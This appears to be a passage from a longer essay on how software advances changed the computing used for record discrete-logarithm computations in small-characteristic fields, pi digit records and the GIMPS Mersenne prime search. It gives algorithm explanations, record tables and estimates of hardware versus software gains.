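The new factoring algorithm of 1996 improved efficiency by a factor of about nine. In 2013, mathematicians found a much larger gain for one kind of discrete logarithm. They set their next record by solving a problem almost twice as long as the one in the previous record, with less than a four-thousandth of the computing. The two records were only eight months apart, so cheaper hardware explains almost none of the difference.

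### The problem and its easy cases

Dividing successive powers of 2 by 101 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and then 27, since 128 is 27 more than 101. Finding the exponent that gives a remainder of 55 is a discrete logarithm problem, and the answer is 37. One can try every exponent when the divisor is as small as 101. For a prime of several hundred digits, computing the remainder from the exponent is still quick, but nobody knows a quick way to find the exponent from the remainder. The Diffie-Hellman protocol of 1976, which lets two people agree on a secret key over a public line, depends on this difference.

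All the fast methods for finite fields are versions of index calculus, which also works on the small example. The seventh power of 2 leaves 27, or 3³, when divided by 101, so three times the logarithm of 3 must equal 7, up to a multiple of 100, because the powers repeat after 100 steps. The logarithm of 3 is therefore 69, since 3 × 69 = 207. Doubling the target, 55, gives 110, which leaves 9, or 3². The logarithm of 55 is therefore 2 × 69 − 1 = 137, which reduces to 37. A real computation collects relations between many small primes, finds their logarithms by linear algebra, and then connects the target to those primes.

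The remainders modulo a prime p form a finite field, a finite set whose elements one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero). Its characteristic is p, the number of 1s that add up to zero. Other finite fields have pⁿ elements and also have characteristic p. A field has small characteristic when p is small, such as 2 or 3. When p is 2, the elements are polynomials of degree less than n whose coefficients are 0 or 1, so each element can be written in n bits. Polynomials that cannot be factored correspond to primes, and those of low degree correspond to small primes.

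Some cryptographers relied on these fields because of pairings, functions that turn two points on an elliptic curve into an element of a finite field. Pairings made new services possible, such as encrypting a message to somebody's identity or searching encrypted text for a keyword. Shinohara, Shimoyama and colleagues (2012), in *Key Length Estimation of Pairing-based Cryptosystems using η_T Pairing*, called one pairing over fields of characteristic 3 an attractive candidate for practical use. Cryptographers had earlier rejected the curves involved, after a 1993 attack moved the problem from the curve to a finite field, where faster algorithms could solve it, as Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel (2014) recount in *Breaking '128-bit Secure' Supersingular Binary Curves*. They began using the curves again for pairings in 2001, reasoning that a large enough field would still be safe. They used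 an algorithm that Coppersmith had published in 1984 to judge how large the field needed to be.

### What changed in 2013

Before 2013, programs found relations by generating polynomials until some happened to split into factors of low degree. *Indiscreet logarithms in finite fields of small characteristic*, a survey by Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel (2016), puts the probability that a random polynomial of degree q + 1 splits into linear factors at about one in (q + 1)!. For q = 16, that is one in 356 trillion.

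The new methods start from a polynomial that always splits. In a field with q elements, X^q − X is the product of the factors X − μ, one for each element μ. If we replace X by a fraction (αX + β)/(γX + δ) and clear the denominators, the result still splits, and varying the four coefficients gives a large family of such polynomials. Only about one in q³ polynomials of this shape splits, or one in 4,096 for q = 16, but a program can generate those directly. The methods also represent the field so that x^q equals a ratio of two low-degree polynomials. The other side of the equation then becomes a low-degree polynomial, which often splits by chance, and each time it does, we get a relation.

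As a result, the list of "small primes" needs to include only linear polynomials, and the time to find their logarithms grows no faster than a fixed power of the field's length in bits. Antoine Joux, working alone, and a team of Faruk Göloğlu, Robert Granger, Gary McGuire and Jens Zumbrägel found equivalent versions of the method at about the same time.

Most of the remaining work is in connecting the target to the list. This step is called the descent, because the program writes the target as a product of polynomials of lower degree, then does the same to each of those until only linear ones are left. Joux (2013), in *A new index calculus algorithm with complexity L(1/4+o(1))*, introduced a faster descent along with his way of finding relations. The L in the title stands for a running time of

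exp((c + o(1))·(ln N)^α·(ln ln N)^(1−α)),

where N is the number of elements in the field and α is the number in brackets. At α = 1 the time grows exponentially with the length of the problem, and at α = 0 it grows only polynomially. The quadratic sieve for factoring has α = 1/2 and the number field sieve 1/3. For small characteristic, α had stood at 1/3 since Coppersmith's algorithm, and Joux lowered it to 1/4.

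In June 2013, Barbulescu, Gaudry and colleagues went further with *A quasi-polynomial algorithm for discrete logarithm in finite fields of small characteristic*. Their descent substitutes the polynomial being broken down for X in the identity. It collects enough relations to solve a system of linear equations, and the solution expresses that polynomial as a product of others with at most half its degree. Reaching linear polynomials takes only about log₂ n halvings, where n is the length in bits. Each halving replaces one polynomial with many, so the total time is n^O(log n). This is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows, but only logarithmically.

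In 2014, Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel found a different quasi-polynomial algorithm that becomes practical at much smaller sizes. Kleinjung and Wesolowski then proved in *Discrete logarithms in quasi-polynomial time in finite fields of fixed characteristic* (2019) that discrete logarithms can be computed in quasi-polynomial time in every finite field of fixed characteristic.

If the field doubles in length from 10,000 to 20,000 bits and the unknown o(1) terms are set to zero, the work rises by a factor of about 360 quadrillion with the best constant for Coppersmith's algorithm. It rises by a factor of 200 million with the bound that Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel proved for a family of convenient fields. The software gain therefore depends strongly on the size of the field. But these formulas are a poor guide to which method is faster at a given size. The work grows most slowly with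 the algorithm of Barbulescu and colleagues, yet by 2020 the leading record-setters knew of nobody who had used its descent for the final stage of a computation.

### The records

The table lists the main computations. The core-hours come from the teams' papers and announcements and are for different processors. "Special form" marks Kummer and twisted Kummer fields, whose symmetries make the problem much easier.

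| Bits | Characteristic | Date | Team | Core-hours | Special form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 923 | 3 | June 2012 | Hayashi and colleagues | 896,000 | no |
| 1,778 | 2 | February 2013 | Joux | under 220 | yes |
| 1,971 | 2 | February 2013 | Göloğlu and colleagues | 3,132 | yes |
| 4,080 | 2 | March 2013 | Joux | under 14,100 | yes |
| 6,120 | 2 | April 2013 | Göloğlu and colleagues | 750 | yes |
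| 6,168 | 2 | May 2013 | Joux | under 550 | yes |
| 4,404 | 2 | January 2014 | Granger and colleagues | 52,240 | no |
| 9,234 | 2 | January 2014 | Granger and colleagues | about 400,000 | yes |
| 3,796 | 3 | September 2014 | Joux and Pierrot | under 8,600 | no |
| 1,279 | 2 | October 2014 | Kleinjung | under 35,000 | no |
| 4,841 | 3 | July 2016 | Adj and colleagues | about 1.75 million | no |
| 30,750 | 2 | May 2019 | Granger and colleagues | about 25.4 million | yes |

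For the 2012 record, Hayashi, Shimoyama and colleagues (2012), in *Breaking pairing-based cryptosystems using η_T pairing over GF(3^97)*, ran the older function field sieve on 252 processor cores for 148.2 days. The first records after the advance took a tiny fraction of that computing. Even the 9,234-bit record, with ten times as many bits, took less than half as much as the 2012 record. That tenfold rise came entirely from better algorithms and the choice of easier fields rather than from hardware.

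Göloğlu, Granger and colleagues (2013) solved the 6,120-bit problem in one core-month. They point out that their field had 50% more bits than the 4,080-bit field Joux had solved three weeks earlier, yet the computation took 5% of the core-hours.

A fair estimate of the software gain requires comparing similar fields. The 923-bit field of 2012 and the 3,796-bit field of 2014 both have characteristic 3 and no special form. The later computation took about a hundredth of the core-hours for a field four times as long, so k was at least 100. Extrapolating the old method's running-time formula from 923 bits to 3,796 would put k above 10¹⁷, but there is no reason to trust the formula over so large a range.

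Nobody put 900,000 core-hours into the new algorithm straight away, apparently because two groups were racing to set records. They set five in about 100 days, so a team that repeated the five-month run of 2012 would have been overtaken before finishing. More hardware would also have helped little at first, because some steps of the 2013 methods became too slow in larger fields.

Years later, a new record again required much more computing. Granger, Kleinjung and colleagues (2020), in *Computation of a 30750-Bit Binary Field Discrete Logarithm*, put the 30,750-bit computation at 2,900 core-years, compared with 45 for the 9,234-bit record. That is 64 times as much computing, and 28 times as much as the 2012 record took. They also changed the software. They used the descent from the 2014 quasi-polynomial algorithm recursively, as its inventors had intended, and developed new ways to break down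 low-degree polynomials. These replaced the computationally intensive Gröbner basis calculations (a way of solving systems of polynomial equations) that every record since early 2013 had needed.

The running-time formulas give a rough idea of how much of the last jump came from hardware. If the L(1/4) formula holds with c at about 0.7, 64 times the computing would have taken the 2014 methods from 9,234 bits to about 13,000. The quasi-polynomial formula implies that a 64th of the computing used for 30,750 bits would have been enough for about 27,000. By either estimate, hardware accounts for roughly 4,000 of the 21,500 additional bits, or about a fifth. The estimates are less reliable than their agreement suggests, since both set o(1) to zero and fields of the convenient form exist only at certain lengths.

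### Where the computing came from

The computations ran on ordinary academic machines. The 2012 record used 21 personal computers, according to *Japanese researchers achieve world record cryptanalysis of next-generation cryptography* (2012). Göloğlu and colleagues ran their 1,971-bit computation on a cluster. For the 2019 record, the Swiss university EPFL provided computing through its scientific computing service and its computer science school.

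The 2019 computation depended more on a long running time than on a large number of machines. It ran for about 990 days from September 2016, on an average of roughly 1,070 cores. Compared with 2012, the team used about four times as many cores for almost seven times as long. In the six scheduled steps that lasted a month or more, average use ranged from about 500 to 1,600 cores, with no steady rise. The team seems to have used whatever share of a cluster it could get.

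University clusters have a largely fixed capacity in the short run, so the record computation could have been reallocation in the strict sense if it displaced other scientists' jobs rather than filling gaps in the schedule. Granger and colleagues do not report which it did.

### Length in bits as a measure of output

Measured in bits, output rose 33-fold between 2012 and 2019, but the difficulty of a field also depends heavily on its form. Kleinjung's 1,279-bit field has a prime number of bits and no convenient symmetry. If he used close to his stated limit of four core-years, it took around 60 times as much computing as Joux's 6,168-bit field, which has almost five times as many bits. In April 2013, when records in special fields passed 6,000 bits, the record for binary fields of prime degree was 809 bits. The team that set it still used the function field sieve.

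Granger and colleagues say they "cooked up" the length of 30,750 bits to set a record. This number equals 3 × 10 × (2¹⁰ + 1), which gives the field a symmetry that links linear polynomials in groups of up to 3,075. The program needs to find only one logarithm per group, which reduces the number of unknowns from over a billion to 349,185. The choice also makes the descent easier and removes certain polynomials that the algorithm cannot break down.

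For cryptographers, the more useful measure is the work needed to break a field proposed for use. None of the fields in the pairing literature had the special form, so it was unclear at first whether the new records threatened them. Gora Adj and three colleagues studied a 4,404-bit field designed for 128-bit security, meaning that an attack should take about 2¹²⁸ operations, and estimated that the new methods reduced this to 2^94.6. In January 2014, Granger and colleagues broke the field with about 2⁴⁸ multiplications by using a better representation of it and avoiding work in larger fields wherever possible. This was the third-largest computation in the table up to that date, but 4,404 bits was not a record length.

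### After cryptographers abandoned the fields

Granger and colleagues concluded that pairings in small characteristic should count as "completely insecure". In their 2020 paper, they added that the promise of the quasi-polynomial algorithms had effectively ended the use of these fields in discrete-logarithm cryptography, although nobody had seriously tested those algorithms. This removed the main practical reason to run larger computations. Cryptographers compute discrete logarithms in a proposed field to learn whether it is safe, and once they have stopped using such fields, they learn little they need from a larger computation.

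Researchers had spent years making pairings on these curves run faster, and the advance left most of that work without a purpose. The k-fold ceiling on total output assumes that a better algorithm doesn't change the value of other programs. But a better code-breaking algorithm can make other people's programs worthless, so its effect on total output could be negative, although users are better off knowing that a system is weak than trusting it by mistake.

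Large computations continued on prime fields, which still protect internet traffic. The 2013 advance did not help with these fields because they lack the structure it relies on. The 768-bit record of 2016 and the 795-bit record of 2019 each took more core-years than the 30,750-bit computation. This pattern resembles the model's cases with σ below 1, where hardware moves away from the use that improved. But the teams were mostly different, and there is no sign that anyone moved machines from one problem to the other.

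The 2019 team used so much computing to see whether the quasi-polynomial descent worked on a large scale. They also expected to discover new techniques along the way, since a 4,404-bit computation had led to that algorithm. Finally, they wanted to deter cryptographers who still proposed systems based on small characteristic. One recent encryption scheme used binary fields of prime degree, with about 16,000 bits for its lower security level. The record did not break that scheme, because the 30,750-bit field does not have prime degree. The team called exactly how hard such fields are "an open, but not particularly pressing question".

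## Digits of pi: records that came to need fewer processors

The decimal digits of pi never end, so a longer record is always possible. In August 2009 a Japanese group announced a record set on a supercomputer with more than 10,000 processor cores. That December a French programmer, Fabrice Bellard, passed it on a desktop computer with four cores, and no supercomputer has held the record since. Pi records still run on a handful of processor chips. The number field sieve had also reduced the hardware needed for factoring records, but within three years the factorers were using more computing than before.

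### Faster ways to compute pi

For centuries people computed pi from series for the arctangent, such as John Machin's formula of 1706:

π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239), where arctan x = x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − …

Each term of the series for 1/5 adds about 1.4 digits, so n digits take roughly n terms in all. Each term requires dividing an n-digit number by a small one, so the work grows as n² and twice as many digits take four times as long. William Shanks, an English schoolmaster, reached 607 places in 1853 (Samora 2026, *The Afterlife of Pi*). Computers reached 2,037 digits in 1949 and a million in 1973.

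Computing many more digits required fast multiplication. The school method takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. The fast method applies a Fourier transform to both numbers, multiplies the results entry by entry and transforms back, which takes only slightly more than n log n steps. Programs that test large primes use the same method.

In 1976 Richard Brent and Eugene Salamin independently found a method that exploits it. The method starts with a = 1, b = 1/√2, t = 1/4 and p = 1. Each round replaces a with (a + b)/2 and b with √(ab), subtracts p times the square of the change in a from t, and then doubles p. The estimate of pi is (a + b)²/(4t). It is 3.1406 after one round, and each later round roughly doubles the number of correct digits, so about 40 rounds are enough for 2.6 trillion digits. If M(n) is the time to multiply two n-digit numbers, the total time to compute n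 digits of pi grows as M(n) log n.

Nearly all recent records use a series by the brothers David and Gregory Chudnovsky, which adds 14 digits per term:

1/π = 12 Σ (−1)ʲ (6j)! (13591409 + 545140134j) / ((3j)! (j!)³ 640320^(3j+3/2)), summed from j = 0

Adding billions of terms one by one at full length would again take about n² steps. Binary splitting avoids this by halving the series repeatedly until each piece is a single term. For each piece, the program keeps three whole numbers, P, Q and T, where T/Q is the sum of that piece. It joins two neighbouring pieces with P = P₁P₂, Q = Q₁Q₂ and T = T₁Q₂ + P₁T₂. Most of these multiplications involve fairly short numbers, and only the last few involve enormous ones.

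Bellard (2010), in *Computation of 2700 billion decimal digits of Pi using a Desktop Computer*, gives the total work for the Chudnovsky series as M(n)(log n)², which grows faster than the total for Brent–Salamin. If M(n) grows as n log n, going from a million digits to a trillion takes 4 million times the work with Brent–Salamin, 8 million times with Chudnovsky and a trillion times with arctangents. The growth rates favour Brent–Salamin for record attempts, and the Japanese group used it, but Bellard chose the Chudnovsky series.

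### The two records of 2009

Daisuke Takahashi ran the Japanese computation on T2K, a supercomputer at the University of Tsukuba. The table compares the two records.

| | T2K supercomputer | Bellard's desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2.58 trillion | 2.70 trillion |
| Processor cores | 10,240 (AMD Opteron, 2.3 GHz) | 4 (Intel Core i7, 2.93 GHz) |
| Peak speed, operations per second | 94.2 trillion | 46.9 billion |
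| Main computation | 29 hours | 116 days |
| Core-hours for the main computation | 298,000 | 11,100 |
| Core-hours for checking | 456,000 | 1,500 |

In his *Frequently Asked Questions*, Bellard calculates how the small machine made up for its lower speed. T2K was about 2,000 times as fast at its peak, but his computation ran 96 times as long, which implies that it was roughly 20 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, the longer run accounts for about 60% of the gap in speed and the greater efficiency for about 40%.

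That factor of 20 is an upper estimate of the software gain, because it also includes the slowdown from running one calculation on 640 separate computers. Programs for pi spend much of their time moving data. On T2K the data had to travel between machines, so Takahashi could not use the processors' full speed. Brent–Salamin also works with full-length numbers in every round, while binary splitting does much of its work on numbers that fit in a processor's cache, the small, fast memory on the chip.

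A third computation gives a rough check. According to Numberworld's *Pi*, a list of large computations, two users of a program called y-cruncher computed 50 billion digits in December 2009 on four Opteron chips of the same model as T2K's. They needed 7.6 core-hours per billion digits, compared with 116 for Takahashi. Longer numbers take more work per digit, and allowing for this reduces the ratio from 15 to about 10. So on the same chips, better software and the use of a single machine together gave about a tenfold gain. The rest of Bellard's advantage in core-hours, a factor of nearly 3, probably came mostly from a newer processor. The check is rough because y-cruncher is not Bellard's program and the single machine had four times the memory of a T2K node.

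Bellard's gain came from careful programming of known methods. The finished result needed about 170 times as much memory as the 6 GiB in his computer, so he kept the numbers on five hard disks and tried to read and write them as little as possible. For the largest multiplications, he used a transform based on whole numbers instead of the usual floating-point one. Each number then expanded by a factor of 2.2 during the multiplication instead of about 4.5, which by his formula roughly halves disk traffic. He also cancelled common factors from the fractions during the computation.

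Bellard saved even more on checking. Takahashi computed every digit a second time with a different algorithm, which took 44.5 hours. Bellard checked only the last few digits, using a formula that gives digits at a chosen position without computing the ones before it. An error earlier in the calculation would almost certainly have changed those digits, unless it was in the final multiplication, which he tested separately. In *Pi Computation Record*, Bellard (2009) reports that nine desktop computers checked the digits in 34 hours, and that his main machine could have done it in 13 more days. The table uses the 13 days, plus three for checking the conversion to decimal. Including the checks, he used about a sixtieth of Takahashi's core-hours.

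### From five disks to two petabytes

Shigeru Kondo and Alexander Yee, who wrote y-cruncher, took the record the following year. They write in *5 Trillion Digits of Pi* that Bellard's result had made it clear that personal computers could go a lot further. Kondo dedicated a machine with 12 cores and 16 disks to the job for 90 days. Better software had therefore led hobbyists, who could never have competed with a supercomputer, to commit some hardware to computing pi. Their run took 2.3 times as many core-hours as Bellard's, but still less than a tenth of Takahashi's.

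All later records have used y-cruncher. The table lists a selection.

| Completed | Digits, trillions | Processor chips (cores) | Days | Storage available, TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 2.6 | 2,560 (10,240) | 1.2 | 20 (memory) |
| December 2009 | 2.7 | 1 (4) | 116 | 7.5 |
| August 2010 | 5 | 2 (12) | 90 | 32 |
| October 2011 | 10 | 2 (12) | 371 | 48 |
| December 2013 | 12.1 | 2 (16) | 94 | 72 |
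| November 2016 | 22.5 | 4 (72) | 105 | 120 |
| January 2019 | 31.4 | 2 (undisclosed) | 121 | 240 |
| May 2024 | 202 | 2 (128) | 104 | 1,720 |
| April 2025 | 300 | 2 (192) | 225 | 1,475 |
| November 2025 | 314 | 2 (384) | 110 | 2,090 |

The 300-trillion-digit run by Linus Media Group, a video producer, lost about 50 of its 225 days to power cuts and other outside problems, according to Numberworld's *News (2025)* (2025). StorageReview, a website that tests storage hardware, set the record of 314 trillion digits on a single server. That record was still the newest on Yee's page *y-cruncher* in late October 2026.

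The number of cores rose almost a hundredfold after Bellard's record, mainly because manufacturers put more of them on each chip. The latest run took about a million core-hours, over three times as many as T2K's main computation, and produced 122 times as many digits. But core-hours overstate the work done, since the processors were idle for much of the time.

### Processors waiting for storage

*Google Cloud Topples the Pi Record* (Yee, 2019) reports processor utilization in six record runs. It fell from about 77% in 2011 to 37% in 2013, 22% in 2016 and 12% in 2019. Yee gives 36% for 2010, but he and Kondo had earlier called the program's reading for that run inaccurate and put the true value at about 85%, which makes the decline steady. In the 2019 run, the storage delivered 2 to 3 GB a second. Yee, who called computation "effectively free," estimated that at 20 GB a second the run would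 have taken less than one month instead of four.

For their 2013 record, Kondo and Yee computed about five times as fast as in 2011. Roughly a factor of 2 came from losing less time to disk failures, and the rest from better software and a newer machine. They could have tried for 20 trillion digits, but *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi* explains that they decided against it because of the space it would take. They computed only 21% more digits than in 2011 and took most of the benefit as a shorter run.

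Software has done little to reduce the storage needed per digit. Takahashi used about 5 bytes of memory per digit, and Bellard 2.7 bytes of disk. Kondo and Yee used 4.8 in 2010 and 5.5 in 2013, and StorageReview used 5.1 in 2025. TechRadar's *They did it again* gives almost 1.5 PB for the 202-trillion-digit run, or about 7 bytes per digit, which may include the stored result. A team that wants twice as many digits needs about twice the storage, however good its program is.

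Processors and storage are therefore close to perfect complements in this work. The earlier reasoning about uses of a hardware budget also applies to two inputs of one program. If the elasticity of substitution between them is well below 1, making processors more productive leaves some of them idle, and a team with money to spend buys drives. Before its 202-trillion-digit record, StorageReview compared a 128-core machine with a 256-core one and saw little difference in performance.

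The latest record used three times as many cores and a server whose storage was 1.7 to 4.8 times as fast, depending on the pattern of access. Digits per day rose only about 1.5-fold, which is far below the increase in cores and close to the 1.7-fold gain for scattered writes, the smallest of the storage improvements. The processors and the operating system also changed, so the comparison cannot prove which part limited the machine's speed.

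### How much are more digits worth?

Low demand for digits could have kept people from devoting more processors to pi even if storage had not been a limit. About 40 decimals are enough to calculate the circumference of the observable universe to within the width of an atom. Bellard said he was not especially interested in the digits and that arithmetic on such huge numbers has little practical use.

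More digits are occasionally useful. Eurasia Review's *Pi* reports that in April 2026 the mathematician Michael Kleber found that every possible 13-digit sequence appears within the first 294.4 trillion digits. This is close to the roughly 300 trillion expected if the digits were random. For 14-digit sequences the expected figure is about 3,300 trillion, so the next result of this kind would need more than ten times as many digits as the current record.

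Most competitors want the record itself, and a small lead is enough to win it. Bellard beat Takahashi by 5%, and StorageReview beat Linus Media Group by 5%. If we treat the two runs of 2009 as one owner's response to a 20-fold gain, the 5% rise in output implies an elasticity of about 0.02 between digits of pi and other uses of computers. An elasticity that low would free nearly all the hardware for those other uses.

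But that estimate is an upper limit on what low demand can explain, because Bellard was also short of disk space. His computation needed 7.2 of his 7.5 TB, so he could hardly have calculated more digits even if he had wanted to. Kondo and Yee also nearly filled their disks in 2013.

The 314-trillion-digit run separates the two explanations better. At 5.1 bytes per digit, StorageReview's drives had room for about 400 trillion digits, so space did not prevent a longer run. StorageReview evidently didn't think one was worth the extra month or so, and stopped at a number that begins like pi, as Google's Emma Haruka Iwao had in 2019 with 31,415,926,535,897 digits.

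Low demand cannot be the whole explanation, since the storage behind the record grew almost 300-fold after 2009. Much of that growth came from companies with storage to advertise. The drive maker Solidigm backed the 202-trillion run, and its competitor KIOXIA joined Linus Media Group for the next record. These sponsors paid because the storage requirements that make computing pi difficult also made it a demanding public test of their drives.

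Running time is a less strict limit. In 2019 Yee discouraged runs of more than six months because hardware errors might go undetected. Y-cruncher has since become much better at recovering from failures, and he now guesses that a run becomes pointless only if it would take two to three years, because waiting for faster storage would then produce the result sooner.

Freeing the processors once used for pi records made little difference to total output. *円周率計算桁数世界記録樹立について* (2009), the University of Tsukuba's press release on its record, gives a total of 73.6 hours for the computation and check. They used 99% of the machine, but for less than 1% of a year. The university ran them to test the supercomputer's performance and reliability, and the record was a by-product. A more efficient program on a desktop computer could not have replaced that test, so the supercomputer might not have been free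 for other work even during those three days.

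## Mersenne primes: a volunteer network that reassigns its computers

The teams that set records for factoring and pi mostly worked on one problem at a time. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) uses thousands of volunteers' computers for several kinds of work, and a central server assigns much of it by published rules. Of all the record-setting projects, GIMPS most closely resembles the owner in the model, who has a hardware budget to divide.

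A Mersenne prime is a prime number of the form 2^P − 1. The first four are 3, 7, 31 and 127, with P = 2, 3, 5 and 7. P has to be prime, but that isn't enough, since 2¹¹ − 1 = 2047 = 23 × 89. The largest known prime has been a Mersenne prime for many years because numbers of this form can be tested for primality unusually quickly (Cook, *New Mersenne prime found*). The programmer George Woltman founded the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) in January 1996, and its volunteers have found 18 of the 52 known Mersenne primes.

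### How the server divides the work

Most candidates fail early, in trial factoring, where a program looks for small divisors. Every factor of 2^P − 1 has the form 2kP + 1, so the program can skip most numbers. A second method, P−1, finds larger factors when k is a product of small primes. If neither method finds a factor, a computer runs a full primality test. Until recently, another computer repeated that test years later as a double-check.

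GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* gives the rule for when to stop trial factoring. Factoring continues while it takes less time than the primality test it could save, multiplied by the chance of finding a factor. The chance of a factor between 2ˣ and 2ˣ⁺¹ is about 1/x. For an exponent of 136 million, the program searches up to 2⁷³. The last stretch, from 2⁷² to 2⁷³, has a 1 in 72 chance of success, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 1.4% as long as the test. The next stretch would take twice as long for a slightly smaller chance. The rule divides an owner's computing time well because it makes the last hour of each kind of work worth about the same.

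The server also matches jobs to very different machines. When volunteers let it choose, it applies the thresholds in GIMPS's *PrimeNet Assignment Rules*. A first-time test requires a computer as fast as a 5,500 MHz Pentium 4, an old Intel processor used as the reference for speed. Double-checks require only 800 MHz and trial factoring 50 MHz, while P−1 requires a gigabyte of memory. Computers with poor reliability records get double-checks instead of first-time tests. Volunteers can also pick their own type of work, so the rules control only part of the network's computing time.

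### From two tests to one

GIMPS originally used the Lucas–Lehmer test. To test the Mersenne number 2^P − 1, it starts with 4, then repeatedly squares the current value, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder after division by 2^P − 1. The Mersenne number is prime exactly when the result after P − 2 rounds is zero. For 127, where P is 7, the sequence is 4, 14, 67, 42, 111, 0.

A test at today's sizes takes more than 100 million rounds, and one hardware error ruins the result. About 1.5% of tests were wrong when the computer had reported no serious errors, and about half were wrong when it had reported some. GIMPS therefore ran every test twice, usually about eight years apart, and ran it a third time if the two results disagreed.

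In 2018 the project began using a Fermat probable-prime test for first-time checks. The program starts with 3 and squares it P times, again keeping only remainders. If the Mersenne number is prime, the result is 9. For 127, the sequence is 3, 9, 81, 84, 71, 88, 124, 9. A composite number could pass, but this is so rare that GIMPS runs Lucas–Lehmer tests on any number that passes.

The new test needs about as many squarings as the old one, so the switch saved no time by itself. But the new test consists only of squarings, which allows an error check that adds little work. Robert Gerbicz proposed this check in August 2017, according to Prime-Wiki's *Gerbicz error checking*. Suppose the program saves its result after every 1,000 squarings. Each saved number, squared 1,000 more times, should give the next. Checking each saved number separately would repeat the whole test, so the program checks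 them together. The product of all the saved numbers except the last, squared 1,000 times, should equal the product of all except the first. If the program does this once every million squarings, the extra work is about 0.2%. When a check fails, the program returns to the last good result. The check doesn't work for Lucas–Lehmer because that test includes a subtraction in every round.

This check cut the chance that a first test would miss a prime from 1 or 2% to almost zero. But it cannot detect a faulty program or a volunteer who invents results, so GIMPS still needed double-checks.

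The cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak provided the way to eliminate them. Suppose a volunteer claims that squaring x a total of T times gives y. The volunteer also supplies m, the result halfway through. This splits the claim into two, that x leads to m and that m leads to y, each with T/2 squarings. A random number r combines these into a single claim that x^r·m, squared T/2 times, gives m^r·y. If either of the two claims is wrong, the combined one will almost certainly be wrong too. Doing this eight times leaves 1/256 of the squarings, or 0.4%, for another computer to carry out.

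Hoffmann, Hubáček, Pietrzak and colleagues (2023) note that independent verification used to require repeating the lengthy test. GIMPS added the proofs in September 2020, in version 30.3 of its main program, Prime95. It estimated that verification would take less than 0.5% as much work as repeating the test, and expected throughput to "nearly double" in the long run. It stopped assigning first-time Lucas–Lehmer tests in April 2021. PrimeGrid, a similar project for other kinds of primes, has also replaced double-checks with fast proofs.

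A candidate used to need slightly more than two full tests, counting the occasional third one, and now needs about 1.005. The software gain k for the whole job is therefore about 2, which supports the claim of near-doubling.

In the model, this is a case with σ near zero, because every first test needs exactly one verification. Verification took half of the testing work and became at least 200 times as efficient. Total output rises by a factor of 1.99 if hardware can move freely, but doesn't rise at all if hardware stays where it was, because the computers doing the double-checking run out of results to check.

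### Did first-time testing double?

GIMPS publishes the date by which volunteers had tested every exponent below each million at least once. The table uses these dates and, for the last row, the figure on the project's home page in autumn 2026. A test takes about P squarings of a number with P binary digits, so the last column assumes the work per test grows as P².

| Period | All exponents tested below, millions | Millions per year | Estimated work per year, first row = 1 |
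|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 – October 2020 | 76 to 92 | 5.7 | 1 |
| October – December 2020 | 92 to 100 | 48 | 11 |
| December 2020 – October 2023 | 100 to 114 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| October 2023 – August 2025 | 114 to 138 | 13.6 | 5.4 |
| August 2025 – autumn 2026 | 138 to 143 | about 4.4 | about 2.2 |

The jump in late 2020 came within three months of the release of the proofs, but they can hardly have caused it. About 20,000 exponents in each million survive trial factoring at this size, so a jump of eight million would have required some 2,600 tests a day. An archived home page from October 2021 shows GIMPS completing 344 first-time tests in a day. Volunteers must have run most of the tests in this range earlier, while a few unfinished tests delayed the milestone. The estimated work per year fell by about 11% in the three years after December 2020 if the jump is counted in the preceding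 period, but almost doubled if it is counted in the following one. The milestones are too uneven to measure a twofold change, though the first reading is more plausible.

There is also good reason to expect little change so soon. In September 2020, double-checkers were working on exponents near 53 million and first-time testers near 92 million, so a double-check took about a third as much work as a first-time test. Double-checking was also advancing more slowly than first-time testing. At the rates of the previous three years, moving every double-checking machine to first-time tests would have raised the number of those tests by only about 15 to 25%.

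Most of these machines could not have been reassigned anyway. Only the computer that runs a test can produce its proof, so every old Lucas–Lehmer result still needed a double-check. The range of fully verified exponents grew by 12 million in the three years before December 2020 and by another 12 million in the three years after. It reached 84 million in autumn 2026. First-time testing had already reached 102 million when GIMPS stopped assigning Lucas–Lehmer tests, so at recent rates the backlog will take another two to four years to clear. Some of the computers that finish it will also be too slow for first-time tests under the present rules.

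The project can adjust its factoring rule sooner. Finding a factor used to save two tests and now saves one test plus a small verification, so trial factoring should stop about one doubling of the search limit earlier. By the project's formula, stopping earlier frees less than 3% of one test's running time for each candidate.

### Graphics processors and a rented supercomputer

The other software change was GpuOwl, a program Mihai Preda wrote in 2017 to test Mersenne numbers on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. GIMPS already had a GPU program for these tests, and GPUs were already much faster than ordinary processors at trial factoring, as Prime-Wiki's *GIMPS type of work* explains.

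The software gain here is hard to express as one figure because it varies so much between machines. GpuOwl doesn't run on ordinary processors, so k is 1 on most of the machines the project already had. On a GPU that nobody could previously use well for testing, k could be very large. The k-fold ceiling on total output is then of little use, because the software mainly adds to the hardware that the project can use.

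That hardware took time to arrive in quantity. In December 2018, Patrick Laroche of Ocala, Florida, found 2^82,589,933 − 1, a prime with just under 25 million digits, running Prime95 on his own hardware. According to Scientific American's *Record-Breaking Prime Number, 41 Million Digits Long, Blows Mathematicians’ Mind*, hobbyists found 17 of the project's 18 primes on their personal computers.

The exception came from Luke Durant, a researcher in San Jose and former NVIDIA employee, who joined in October 2023. He built a system to run the project's software on rented cloud GPUs, and by the time of his discovery he had thousands of them in 24 datacenter regions across 17 countries (GIMPS, 2024). On October 11, 2024, a GPU in Dublin found that 2^136,279,841 − 1 was probably prime, and a Lucas–Lehmer test in San Antonio, Texas, confirmed it the next day. The number has 41,024,320 digits, over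 16 million more than Laroche's, and was the project's first new prime in almost six years. It was still the largest known prime in autumn 2026.

Durant spent around $2 million, according to a Washington Post figure cited in Popular Science's *Man spent $2 million to find new largest prime number*. This is an unusually direct estimate of the value of the hardware's other uses. It is probably too high, because Durant planned to rent GPUs at the steep discounts cloud companies offer when demand is low, and many would otherwise have been idle. The cloud companies therefore gave up little by renting them out, like the owners of the desktops that ran overnight to factor RSA-129.

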